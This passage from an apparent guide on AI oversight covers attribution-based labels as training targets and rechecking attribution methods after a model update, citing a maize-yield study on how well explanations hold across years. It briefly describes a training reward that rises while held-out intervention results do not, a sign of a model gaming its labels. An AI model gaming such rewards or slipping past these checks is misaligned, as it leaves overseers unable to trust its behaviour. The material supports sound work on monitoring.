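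Every answer gets a label when attributions are used as training targets, so both the "dependent" and "not dependent" labels must be accurate. Suppose the overseer labels an answer "dependent" only when both independent methods flag it. This produces 36 false positives and 51 false negatives, or 87 wrong labels in 1,000. Labelling every answer "not dependent" would produce 100, only 13 more. Requiring agreement improves the flags but slightly lowers the balanced accuracy of the labels, from 0.75 with a single method to 0.725.

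Labels from interventions are preferable when the overseer has the resources to produce them. If the training reward keeps rising while results on the intervention reserved for evaluation don't improve, the overseer should stop training on those labels.

### Rechecking after a change

A method that passes these tests can fail later, even if its results are highly reproducible. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi, 2026) used maize trials to test whether explanations hold from one year to the next. It summarised growing conditions with 16 measures, such as heat and water availability. For each year from 2019 to 2023, it compared an explanation built from the preceding five years with one built from that year's data. It measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 when two explanations put the same relative weight on every measure and about 0 when they are unrelated.

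Explanations of average yield had a high median similarity of 0.83, but the median was only 0.30 for explanations of how the effect of a plant's genes on yield varied with the environment. A similarity of 0.30 is weak because two random lists of 16 scores typically have a similarity about 0.25 above or below zero.

Noise in building the explanations can't account for most of the drop. From 2020 to 2023, genetic explanations rebuilt from resampled data for the same period had similarities of 0.77 to 0.95, but similarity with the following year was only 0.01 to 0.36. How reliably the genetic effect was measured also didn't predict which explanations would last. In 2019, the correlation between estimates from two halves of the plants was 0.35, yet the explanation had a similarity of 0.82 with the following year's. In 2020, the correlation was 0.80, but the similarity was 0.006.

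The similarity of the genetic explanations also depended on how the researchers split the data. It was 0.51 instead of 0.30 when they divided growing sites at random, ignoring the year. Held-out cases for an attribution method should therefore come from a later period than the cases used to set it up.

Detailed explanations can stay similar across years. The genetic explanations for grain moisture had a median similarity of 0.86. The study covers one crop and few years, and it refitted the models to new data, so it can't separate changes in the environment from changes in the models. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi make the same point about the drop for yield.

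An overseer can separate the two more easily by keeping a fixed set of test cases and a second set of recent ones. After a model update, the overseer must rerun the interventions on both sets. If only the kind of input has changed, only the recent cases need testing. Until the method passes again, the overseer can still use its flags to choose what to read, but shouldn't use its scores as audit evidence or training labels.
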